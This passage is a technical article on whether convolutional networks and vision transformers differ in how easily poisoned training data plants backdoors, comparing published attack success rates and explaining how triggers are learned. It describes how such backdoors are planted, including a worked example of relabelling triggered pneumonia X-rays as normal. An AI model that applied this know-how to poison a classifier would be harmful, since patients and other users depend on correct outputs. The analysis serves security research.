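# Training-data poisoning in convolutional networks and vision transformers: does architecture change vulnerability?

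## Convolutional networks, vision transformers and poisoned training data

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "normal" for a chest X-ray. Engineers start with a function that has millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They feed it labelled training images and adjust the parameters step by step until its answers agree with the labels. The trained model's behaviour therefore depends on those images and labels, so anyone who can alter some of them can influence it. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training images or labels to make the trained model misbehave.

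Two designs dominate image classification. The convolutional network (CNN), the standard choice through the 2010s, applies small learned filters across the image, layer by layer. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, cuts the image into squares and relates them to one another using a calculation called self-attention. Because the two designs process images so differently, one might learn a pattern planted in the training data more easily than the other.

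### From pixels to a class in a convolutional network

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights, typically 3 by 3 pixels across and three colour channels deep, so 27 weights in all. At each position in the image the network multiplies these weights by the pixel values under them, adds up the products and a constant, and sets any negative result to zero:

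$$h_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{u,v,c} w_{uvc}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c}\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $w$ the filter, $b$ the constant, $u$ and $v$ run over the nine pixels under the filter, and $c$ runs over the colours. The results for all positions form a map of where one pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. A layer has many filters, and their stacked maps are the input to the next layer.

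*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, which have a simple structure. The first layer has 64 filters and the last convolutional layers have 512. Five pooling steps each keep only the largest value in every 2-by-2 block, which halves the grid's width and height, so the 224-by-224 grid shrinks to 7-by-7. Three more layers combine all the values in that grid into 1,000 scores, one per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

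The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines the receptive field of a value inside a convolutional network as the region of the image that the value can depend on, and notes that a deeper network widens it. In VGG, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after one layer, 5 by 5 after two and 7 by 7 after three, and pooling speeds up the growth. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within the receptive field tends towards a Gaussian bell shape in deep networks, so the region that matters in practice, the effective receptive field, takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one.

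The design therefore builds in two assumptions before training, of the kind researchers call inductive biases. The first is locality, which means that neighbouring pixels are assumed to be related and distant ones are combined only in late layers. The second is that a pattern can be detected in the same way wherever it appears. Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so if a pattern moves, the response moves with it.

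### From pixels to a class in a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) dropped most of those assumptions. They took the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) had introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and applied it to images with as few changes as possible.

A ViT first cuts the image into squares, each of which is a token. (Papers on ViTs often call the squares "patches", a word that poisoning research also uses for a small local trigger.) With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. Each token holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, which a single learned linear map turns into a vector. In the model size called ViT-Base, this vector also has 768 entries. The network then adds a position embedding to each vector, which is a learned vector of the same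 length for that place in the sequence. Without position embeddings, the model could not distinguish an image from the same image with its squares shuffled. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about which squares are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of the image from data. Finally, the network adds a learned vector called the class token to the sequence, bringing the total to 197 vectors. The class token has no image content of its own and collects the information needed for classification.

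The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-Base. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between the vectors, and a small two-layer network then processes each vector separately. A final linear layer converts the class token's vector into class scores.

Self-attention works as follows. Three learned matrices turn every vector in the sequence into a query, a key and a value. Stacking these as rows gives the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the output is

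$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds one score for every pair of tokens: the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, which is large when the two match. Division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. If a token's scaled scores against three tokens are 2, 0 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiplication by $V$ then replaces each token's vector with the weighted average of all the values.

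For the 224-by-224 image, this produces a table of 197 × 197 weights. The network computes a new table for each image, whereas a CNN's filter weights stay fixed after training. Each layer of ViT-Base has 12 heads that do this calculation in parallel, each with keys of length 64, and the layer combines their results.

A single attention layer connects every token with every other, so opposite corners of an image can interact in the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues calculate that a convolutional network with ordinary filters of width $k$ needs a stack of roughly $n/k$ layers to connect any two of $n$ positions.

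How a ViT uses this freedom depends on its training. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far across the image each head's weights reach, averaged over 5,000 images. In models trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million images, some heads in the lowest layers drew mostly on nearby tokens and others on the whole image. In the highest layers, all heads were global. In large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, a public set of 1.3 million images, the lowest layers had not learned to work locally, and accuracy was much worse. A ViT therefore needs enough training data to learn the locality that is built into a CNN.

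Dosovitskiy and colleagues found the same dependence in accuracy. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets (widely used CNNs with shortcut connections between layers) of similar size, but they matched or outperformed the ResNets when trained on 14 to 300 million images. ViTs therefore often receive more pretraining than the CNNs they are compared with, as in *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (Vlachogiannis and Koutsomitropoulos, 2025), and the effect of pretraining can then be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

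Some models in each family borrow design features from the other. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Swin, a ViT that computes attention only within local windows of 7 by 7 tokens, shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, and merges neighbouring tokens in deeper layers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a ResNet redesigned step by step to resemble a transformer. It divides the input into small squares and uses larger filters, but has no attention. Such models fall between a 2015-style ResNet and a plain ViT, so results for those two may reveal little about them.

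### What an attacker wants from poisoned data

In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by goal into backdoor, targeted and untargeted ones.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a pattern called the trigger is present. A patch trigger covers only part of the image, such as a small square in one corner. A blended trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The model performs normally on images without the trigger, so a backdoor is hard to notice. A hospital that tested the model on its own ordinary scans, for example, would see nothing wrong.

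In a targeted attack, the attacker tries, without using a trigger, to make the model misclassify one particular test image. In the setting described in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), the attacker cannot modify that image and can influence its classification only through the training set.

Availability poisoning is an untargeted attack meant to lower a model's overall accuracy on ordinary images. It is the least stealthy of these attacks because any proper test reveals the damage, but by then the victim may have spent a great deal on training.

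Zhao and colleagues use capacity to explain why a few poisoned images can have an effect among thousands of clean ones. Deep networks have so many parameters that they can reach zero training error even when the training labels are completely random. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can also learn one extra rule about a corner square, and doing so need not reduce its accuracy on clean images. This argument applies to both CNNs and ViTs.

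Attacks also differ in what happens to the labels. A relabelled poison, known in the literature as a "dirty-label" poison, is an image whose label the attacker has changed to the attacker's class. In the simplest case, label flipping, the attacker changes the label and leaves the pixels alone. In the classic backdoor, the attacker also adds the trigger to, say, pneumonia images and marks them "normal", so that only the trigger explains the label. The weakness of relabelled poisons is that a radiologist who compares the image with its label can spot the mismatch.

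A clean-label poison still carries the label a human would give it. This makes a backdoor harder to plant, because if the trigger sits on normal X-rays correctly labelled "normal", the network can learn the class from the ordinary anatomy and ignore the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes one way around this. The attacker first alters the pixels slightly to make the ordinary features harder to learn from, so the trigger becomes the more useful clue.

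### What the attacker can touch and know

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks along five dimensions, according to the OECD's summary: the type of system, the stage of the life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge of the learning process. What a poisoning experiment can prove depends mostly on the attacker's access and knowledge.

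The poisoner can add, alter or replace some of the training data but cannot change the training code or the finished parameters. (NIST (2023), in the earlier edition, listed direct tampering with the model separately, as model poisoning.) *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes attackers who may change data points only within a fixed bound from those who may replace points with anything they like. Unlike targeted and availability attacks, a backdoor also requires access after deployment, because someone has to put the trigger on the image that the model is meant to misread. In a hospital, the number of images an attacker can plausibly reach limits the scale of any poisoning attack.

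An attacker's knowledge is usually classed as white-box, grey-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows the training data, architecture and parameters, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. A black-box attacker knows none of the internals and relies on the model's outputs or a stand-in model. White-box experiments measure the worst case. The attacker's knowledge matters especially when comparing architectures. If a ViT resists poisons that were optimised on a ResNet, it may be because ViTs are harder to poison or because the poisons were fitted to a different network. A simple trigger that is not optimised against any model avoids this problem.

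### Measuring an attack

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 chest X-rays, each labelled "pneumonia" or "normal". An attacker adds a small trigger to 100 of the pneumonia images and relabels them "normal". The poison count is 100. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training set, here 100 / 10,000 = 1%. The same 100 images in a set of 100,000 would give a rate of 0.1%, so readers need both the rate and the size of the training set to work out how many images the attacker had to poison.

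The hospital's test set has 1,000 untouched images, 400 with pneumonia and 600 normal. The poisoned model classifies 920 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 92%. It misses 40 pneumonias and raises 40 false alarms. If a model trained on the unpoisoned data also scores about 92%, the backdoor has caused no loss of accuracy that an ordinary test could detect.

Now the tester adds the trigger to the 400 pneumonia images, and the model calls 340 of them "normal". The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test images that receive the attacker's chosen class, is 340 / 400 = 85%. In symbols, with $T$ the set of attacked test images, $x^{+}$ the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ the attacker's class:

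$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in T \text{ with } f(x^{+}) = t}{|T|}$$

The set $T$ should contain only images from classes other than the target. If the tester had also put the trigger on the 600 normal X-rays, and the model had classified all of them as "normal", the ASR would have been 940 / 1,000 = 94%, but most of the "successes" would have been correct diagnoses. The model also misses 40 of the 400 pneumonias (10%) when no trigger is present, so an ASR of 10% here would be no evidence of a backdoor. This baseline matters much more with two classes than with 1,000.

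An attack on one chosen image either works or fails, so researchers have to repeat it to calculate an ASR. If they attack 50 different images, one per training run, and the models classify 30 of them as the attacker's chosen class, the ASR is 60%. Availability poisoning has no chosen class and so no ASR, so researchers measure the drop in clean accuracy instead, for instance from 92% to 71%.

### Poisoning is not the same as an adversarial example

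An adversarial example is an image that someone alters after training to fool an untampered model. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. Many papers compare CNNs and ViTs on adversarial examples, but their results don't carry over to poisoning, because a poisoner alters the training data rather than an image given to an already trained model.

With adversarial examples, training is over and the parameters $\theta^{*}$ are fixed. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to one input $x$ with true label $y$ that makes the model's loss $\ell$, its measure of error, as large as possible:

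$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta^{*}}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

With poisoning, the attacker chooses part of the training data, $D_p$, and the parameters follow from that choice. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) writes this, as is common, as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\max_{D_p} \; J\big(\theta^{*}(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L\big(\theta;\, D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_p\big)$$

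The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which minimises the training loss $L$, and the outer problem is the attacker's objective $J$. A poisoning attacker influences which function the model learns, whereas an attacker who changes only the inputs to a trained model searches for weak points in a function that is already fixed. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between changes to the training data and changes to the input of a model with frozen parameters.

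Robustness to adversarial examples concerns the first problem, and means that no change smaller than $\varepsilon$ flips the answer for this $\theta^{*}$. It doesn't guarantee anything about the different $\theta^{*}$ that training on poisoned data would have produced. A trigger can also exceed $\varepsilon$. For example, a bright square in the corner changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount.

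Adversarial training has had mixed effects on vulnerability to backdoors. It replaces the training images with versions altered to fool the current model, so that the model learns to resist such changes. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports, based on several earlier studies, that models hardened against certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports nearly the opposite on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, the backdoor worked every time with as little as 5% poison, but after adversarial training its success rate never rose above 5% at any poison level tested. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) partly reconciles these results. In its tests on the small-image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the effect depended on which kind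 of alteration the model had trained against and which backdoor it faced. Testing a model against adversarial examples alone therefore can't show whether adversarial training has made it more or less vulnerable to a backdoor.

Vlachogiannis and Koutsomitropoulos cite work in which ViTs needed larger distortions than CNNs before they were fooled. They also cite a finding that this advantage shrinks when the CNNs get similar training. Even if the advantage holds, it applies to models that have already been trained on clean data. Only experiments that poison the training data can show whether a ViT learns a planted trigger more or less readily than a CNN.

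## Backdoor attacks with relabelled images: measured results for both architectures

Planting a backdoor with relabelled images is the simplest way to test both architectures. If the trigger is a fixed pattern, the attack does not depend on the victim's model, so researchers can train a CNN and a ViT on the same poisoned images and compare what each learned.

### Three ways to add a trigger

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, write the alteration as

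$$x^{+} = x \circ (1 - m) + \Delta \circ m$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and $\circ$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the trigger replaces it. Values in between mix the two. For example, with a mask value of 0.2, an original brightness of 100 and a trigger brightness of 200, the new brightness is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120.

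BadNets, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a patch trigger. The mask is 1 inside a small region, often a square in one corner, and 0 everywhere else. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a 3-by-3 square covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, or less than 1%. The Blended attack, also from 2017, sets the mask to the same low value everywhere, so a second picture shows faintly across the whole image.

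WaNet, from 2021, shifts an image's pixels slightly in a smooth, uneven distortion that serves as the trigger. It doesn't fit the formula because it adds no pattern. Doan and colleagues group it with the blended attacks because it affects the whole image.

WaNet's nominal poison rate understates how many training images the attacker alters. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attack adds triggers to a further 20% of the training images but leaves their labels correct. At a nominal poison rate of 10%, the attacker therefore alters 30% of the dataset.

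### Why a model learns the trigger

The victim trains on a mixture of untouched images, $D_b$, and altered ones, $D_m$, without knowing which are which. With $N$ images in total and $t$ as the attacker's class, ordinary training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\,\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+ \sum_{(x^{+},t)\in D_m} \ell\big(f_\theta(x^{+}),\,t\big)\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ for one image is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the image's label. The altered images' total weight in the average loss is the poison rate, $|D_m|/N$.

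CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 500 images from each class except "aeroplane", adds a corner square and relabels all 4,500 of them "aeroplane", for a poison rate of 9%. Of the 5,000 truck images, 4,500 are unchanged and 500 now have the square and the label "aeroplane", so a truck's appearance still predicts "truck" 90% of the time, while the square always predicts "aeroplane".

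At the start of training, the model gives each class a probability of about 0.1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class score is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that class is the label. Each poisoned image therefore pushes the "aeroplane" score up with a strength of about 0.9 and each of the other scores down with a strength of about 0.1. All 4,500 poisoned images do this through the same few pixels. Real aeroplanes also push the "aeroplane" score up, but their shapes, angles and backgrounds differ, so their effects on the filters or attention weights partly cancel out. Zhu and colleagues describe the trigger's contribution as growing roughly in proportion to the number of poisoned images, while the contributions of ordinary features vary more from image to image.

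The loss on the poisoned images rises as the model gets better at recognising trucks. If it classifies a truck with the square as a truck and gives "aeroplane" a probability of 1%, the loss on that image is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If every poisoned image had this loss, together they would add about 0.41 to the average. A model that gives the correct labels of clean images a probability of 90% has a clean loss of only about 0.1, so learning the trigger is now the quickest way to reduce the average loss. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the same kind of images would add less than 0.005, so learning the trigger would barely reduce it.

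The network can remove this loss more easily by learning a single rule, under which the square outweighs everything else, than by memorising each poisoned image. Zhu and colleagues note that such a rule needs only a few neurons. Because the rule depends on the square rather than the truck, it also works on images the model has never seen.

Clean accuracy stays high because the rule has no effect when the square is absent. The model then classifies the image by its ordinary features, which stay accurate because untouched images make up most of the loss. Zhu and colleagues measured this with a small residual CNN on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 91.19% after training on clean data and 90.46% after training with 10% BadNets poison, but the poisoned model's attack success rate (ASR) was 99.93%. Clean accuracy and ASR were 90.30% and 98.63% with Blended poison, and 89.71% and 92.27% with WaNet.

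In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added a two-layer side branch to this CNN, running directly from the image to the classifier, and averaged the outputs of the branch and the main network. During the first few epochs (passes through the training data), the side branch had a higher ASR than the main network but lower clean accuracy, so it learned the triggers sooner while learning less about the ordinary classes.

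However, models don't always learn the trigger first. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a residual CNN usually fitted poisoned images faster than clean ones, but fitted them more slowly with BadNets, even though the final ASR was high. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random changes engineers make to training images, such as cropping, often damage a small patch trigger. Training settings can therefore affect how easily a model learns a trigger.

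This explanation doesn't depend on convolution or self-attention, so any difference between the two families should be in how much poisoned data an attack needs or in which triggers the models learn most easily.

### An early direct comparison

Doan and colleagues published an early comparison of the two families at the AAAI conference in 2023, though their main aim was a defence for ViTs. They tested two transformers, the original ViT and DeiT, a variant whose training recipe needs less data. The three CNNs were VGG11, ResNet18 and BiT, a large ResNet designed for pretraining. They fine-tuned all five on poisoned data, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images. Their attacker could add poisoned images but could not change the architecture or training settings.

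The three datasets were CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign set GTSRB with 43 classes, and TinyImageNet with 200. Doan and colleagues poisoned less than 10% of each training set. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Trigger | Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 98.47 | 97.82 | 96.95 | 97.17 | 97.09 |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 96.46 | 95.62 | 91.21 | 94.33 | 94.77 |
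| BadNets | TinyImageNet | 98.02 | 95.77 | 88.57 | 96.16 | 96.94 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.98 | 99.99 | 99.71 | 99.92 | 99.99 |
| WaNet | GTSRB | 99.74 | 98.27 | 99.48 | 99.74 | 99.98 |
| WaNet | TinyImageNet | 99.99 | 98.53 | 99.21 | 99.98 | 99.99 |

Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are "at least as vulnerable" as CNNs, and perhaps slightly more so to patch triggers. They report similar results for a single-pixel trigger and for one that imitates a reflection in glass. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) also reports that BadNets succeeds on ViTs.

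The results are strong evidence that ViTs have no general immunity to backdoors. The original ViT had the highest BadNets ASR on all three datasets, and the lowest figure for either transformer in the whole table is 95.62%. (Doan and colleagues put the success rate on ViTs above 96% on every dataset, but their own BadNets figures for DeiT on GTSRB and TinyImageNet are slightly lower.)

The evidence that ViTs are *more* vulnerable is much weaker. On TinyImageNet, DeiT had a lower BadNets ASR than both ResNet18 and BiT. The original ViT and DeiT differed by 2.25 percentage points, about twice the 1.08-point difference between the original ViT and BiT, the most vulnerable CNN on that dataset. With WaNet, DeiT had the lowest ASR of all five models on both GTSRB and TinyImageNet. The ranking of the two families therefore depends on the transformer and the trigger.

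A ceiling effect can also hide differences in vulnerability. ASR can't exceed 100%, so if an attack works on 97% of images for one model, a more vulnerable model can score at most three points higher. If one model needs 50 poisoned images to learn a trigger and another needs 500, an experiment with 5,000 may produce nearly the same ASR for both. The WaNet results are all between 98.27% and 99.99%, too close to the maximum to show much difference.

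A gap of one or two points is weak evidence for a ranking, because Doan and colleagues' results tables give one figure per model and no measure of spread. Chance variation in the test images may not explain the small gaps, since TinyImageNet has 10,000 test images and the standard error of a one-point gap is therefore only about 0.2 points. But results can also change when the whole attack is repeated with a new random choice of images to poison, and Wu and colleagues report that an attack's success often varies widely between such repeats.

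VGG11 is the clearest outlier, with the lowest BadNets ASR on every dataset. Weaker learning overall can't fully explain this. On GTSRB, VGG11's clean accuracy was 98.05%, almost level with the ViT's 98.68%, but its BadNets ASR was more than five points lower. Weaker learning may still have contributed on TinyImageNet, where VGG11's clean accuracy was only 61.94%, against 86.46% for the ViT.

### Four architectures in BackdoorBench

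BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under a common procedure, covers much lower poison rates. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on four datasets at rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, or 50, 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. The models were PreAct-ResNet18 (a variant of ResNet18), VGG19-BN (a deeper relative of VGG11), ConvNeXt-tiny (the small version of the transformer-inspired CNN) and ViT-B/16 (a ViT-Base with tokens of 16 by 16 pixels).

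The article exists in two versions, from January and July 2024, and both include the ViT among the models. Their tables give the same clean accuracies, in per cent, after training without poison:

| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN | ConvNeXt-tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65 | 92.09 | 92.4 | 96.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.97 | 66.48 | 73.46 | 84.59 |
| GTSRB | 98.11 | 98.01 | 97.60 | 98.84 |
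| TinyImageNet | 57.81 | 44.94 | 66.11 | 76.98 |

In both versions, Wu and colleagues' comparison of ASR by architecture covers the three CNNs but not the ViT. They ran it at a poison rate of 1% and present the results as a chart. Blended had a similar ASR on all three CNNs. BadNets worked well, especially on VGG19-BN, but WaNet and two other attacks that tailor the alteration to each image were generally less successful on VGG19-BN than on the other two CNNs.

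Doan and colleagues found almost the reverse for BadNets, where the VGG network was the hardest to backdoor. The two VGG models differ in depth and normalisation, and the studies used different training procedures and poison rates, any of which could explain the reversal. If VGG's ranking can change this much between experiments, a difference of a few points between one ViT and one CNN is weak evidence about the two families.

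To look for an explanation, Wu and colleagues gave each trained model a set of images, half of them poisoned, and found the images that activated each neuron most strongly. For each neuron, they calculated the share of those images that were poisoned, then recorded the highest share in each layer. A value near 1 means that the layer contains a neuron that responds almost only to poisoned images. Across the three CNNs, these values followed the ASR closely. PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-tiny had fairly stable values across datasets and attacks, while VGG19-BN's varied widely and were sometimes very low.

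Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cause is residual connections, which are shortcuts between layers that may amplify the trigger's signal as it moves through the network. VGG19-BN has none, while ResNets, ConvNeXt and ViTs all do. If they are right, the main difference would be between VGG and the other architectures, rather than between CNNs and ViTs.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses BackdoorBench's published ViT-B/16 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It leaves out lower poison rates because those attacks were generally unsuccessful. Even at 1%, some of the models had attack success rates of only about 40% to 70%. These success rates are far enough below 100% that differences in vulnerability could be visible.

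### What happens at low poison rates

The most striking result at a low poisoning rate comes from Zhu and colleagues' August 2026 work on decoy shortcuts. They took three clean, pretrained ViTs (ViT-T/16, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16) and fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K (1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes) with BadNets poison. All three models have 12 layers and divide images into patches of the same size, but they differ in the length of each token's vector and the number of attention heads.

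| Model | Vector length | Heads | ASR at 1% poison | ASR at 10% poison | Clean accuracy at 1% | Clean accuracy at 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-T/16 | 192 | 3 | 0.19% | 97.89% | 71.21% | 71.08% |
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 6 | 0.15% | 98.12% | 79.10% | 78.99% |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 12 | 97.02% | 97.27% | 81.90% | 81.55% |

At a poison rate of 1%, the attack failed on the two smaller models, which had ASRs of 0.15% and 0.19%. A model guessing at random among the 1,000 classes would choose the attacker's class 0.1% of the time, so these results are no evidence of a backdoor. ViT-B/16 had an ASR of 97.02% at the same poison rate. Zhu and colleagues raised the poison rate to 10% to get a working attack on the smaller models.

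A shortage of poisoned images doesn't explain why the trigger failed on ViT-T/16 and ViT-S/16. One per cent of ImageNet-1K is about 12,800 images, more than twice as many as 10% of CIFAR-10. An average ImageNet-1K class has about 1,280 images, so the poisoned images outnumbered the genuine images in the attacker's class by roughly ten to one.

The smaller models also had enough capacity for the extra rule, since at 10% poison both learned it almost perfectly and lost no more than 0.13 points of clean accuracy compared with the 1% run. It seems more likely that the training signal at 1% was too weak to teach them the rule in the fine-tuning they received. The learning rate, the number of epochs, the cropping of training images and the starting weights could all affect this. Zhu and colleagues describe the starting weights only as those of a clean pretrained model. The experiment varied the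 size of the model and the amount of poison, so it can't separate these explanations.

ViT-T/16 was not the easiest of the three to backdoor, even though Zhu and colleagues' own side-branch experiment might suggest that simpler networks always learn triggers more readily. The side branch was part of a CNN trained from scratch, whereas the ViTs already had a full set of useful features. A trigger may be the easiest thing to learn before a network has learned any features, but offer less of an advantage once the network can already classify most of the images.

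The 10% column illustrates the ceiling effect. ViT-B/16 was the only one of the three models that the attacker could backdoor with a tenth as much poison, yet at 10% it has the lowest ASR, 97.27%, against 97.89% and 98.12% for the smaller models. A test at 10% alone might have made it look the least vulnerable. The comparison by Doan and colleagues could hide an equally large difference between a ViT and a CNN, in either direction.

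Low poison rates can therefore separate models that look the same at high rates. Zhu and colleagues found this separation only among ViTs, because they tested no CNNs. The failures on ViT-T/16 and ViT-S/16, compared with the successes of BadNets on BackdoorBench's CNNs at the same 1% rate, do not establish that ViTs are more resistant, because the datasets, image sizes and training procedures all differ. These differences matter even for a single architecture. At 1% poison, ViT-B/16 had an ASR of 97.02% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment but only 40% to 70% in some of the BackdoorBench models.

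At low poisoning rates, results also depend more on which images are poisoned. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing these images, using PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At a rate of 10%, most methods gave a similar attack success rate (ASR). At 1%, random selection and selecting images that were hard for the model to assign to one of two classes generally worked better than the other methods. A fair comparison would therefore need to use the same poisoned images for both architectures and repeat the attack with several selections.

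The amount of poison needed also depends on the trigger. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) tests an attack that optimises its trigger in advance on three CNNs and three transformer-based models. The attack's default poison rate is 0.01%, or five images in CIFAR-10. The attacker optimises the trigger on the victim's own architecture in some tests and on a different one in others. When the architectures differ, a low ASR may reflect the mismatch between them rather than the victim's resistance.

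BackdoorBench comes closest to the experiment that would settle the question. It tests the ViT and all three CNNs at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5% as well as at the higher rates, and Wu and colleagues publish the individual results on a leaderboard. But a gap in ASR between the ViT and the CNNs would not necessarily be due to architecture. On TinyImageNet, the ViT's clean accuracy is 11 points above ConvNeXt-tiny's and 32 points above VGG19-BN's. A ViT trained from scratch on only 100,000 images would be unlikely to do so well, so this one was probably pretrained. A difference in its response to a trigger could therefore come from pretraining as easily as from self-attention.

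## How convolution and self-attention process a trigger

A trigger changes the same pixels whether the image goes to a CNN or a ViT, but the change affects the class scores through different operations in each. These differences suggest which triggers each architecture should learn easily, and a few experiments have tested those predictions.

A white square of 30 by 30 pixels in the top-left corner of a 224-by-224 image covers 900 of the 50,176 pixels, or 1.8%.

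### The path through a CNN

In the first layer of a VGG network, the trigger square can change a 3-by-3 filter's output only where the filter's window overlaps it, a block of 31 by 31 positions. Deeper layers combine the responses to the square's edges and flat interior into features that respond to the square as a whole.

Pooling keeps the strongest responses, so the trigger's signal carries forward even if neighbouring responses are weak. Each cell of VGG's final 7-by-7 grid corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of the image, so the square falls within a single cell. Other cells can also depend on the square, because each cell's theoretical receptive field is 212 pixels wide in the 16-layer VGG, but this dependence is usually weak.

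VGG's final layers have separate weights for each cell, so training can tie a feature in the corner cell directly to the attacker's class. A ResNet averages each feature map over the whole grid before classifying the image. A feature that appears in only one of the 49 cells contributes 2% of its strength to that average, so it has to respond very strongly to the trigger. In principle, averaging also makes the trigger's position unimportant.

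### The path through a ViT

In a ViT, the trigger first changes the vectors of the tokens it covers. Let $p$ hold the original pixel values of one token and $t$ the trigger's values, and let $m$ be 1 where the trigger covers the token and 0 elsewhere. With $E$ as the learned linear map and $e$ as the position embedding, and leaving out a constant, the vector is

$$z = E\big((1-m)\circ p\big) + E\big(m\circ t\big) + e$$

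If the trigger covers the whole token, the first term is zero and the vector is identical in every poisoned image. If it covers only part of the token, the vector combines the trigger's fixed contribution with image content that varies. A fully covered token should therefore be easier to recognise.

Self-attention can spread this signal in one layer. Suppose the class token initially gives all 197 vectors the same score, so each has a weight of about 0.5%. If poisoned training raises the trigger token's scaled score by 5, its weight becomes

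$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+196} \approx 0.43$$

where $e$ now stands for the base of natural logarithms. The trigger then supplies 43% of the weighted average that the class token receives, and the other 196 vectors share the rest. Every other token can give it the same weight. Researchers describe this as the trigger capturing attention.

The trigger's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, so a token with a modest weight can still have a large effect. A high weight alone does not determine the class, because poisoned training also has to link that contribution to the attacker's class.

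### How many tokens a trigger touches

A 16-by-16 trigger aligned with the token grid replaces exactly one of the 196 tokens. Shifting it eight pixels right and eight down still alters 256 pixels, but the trigger now covers a quarter of each of four tokens.

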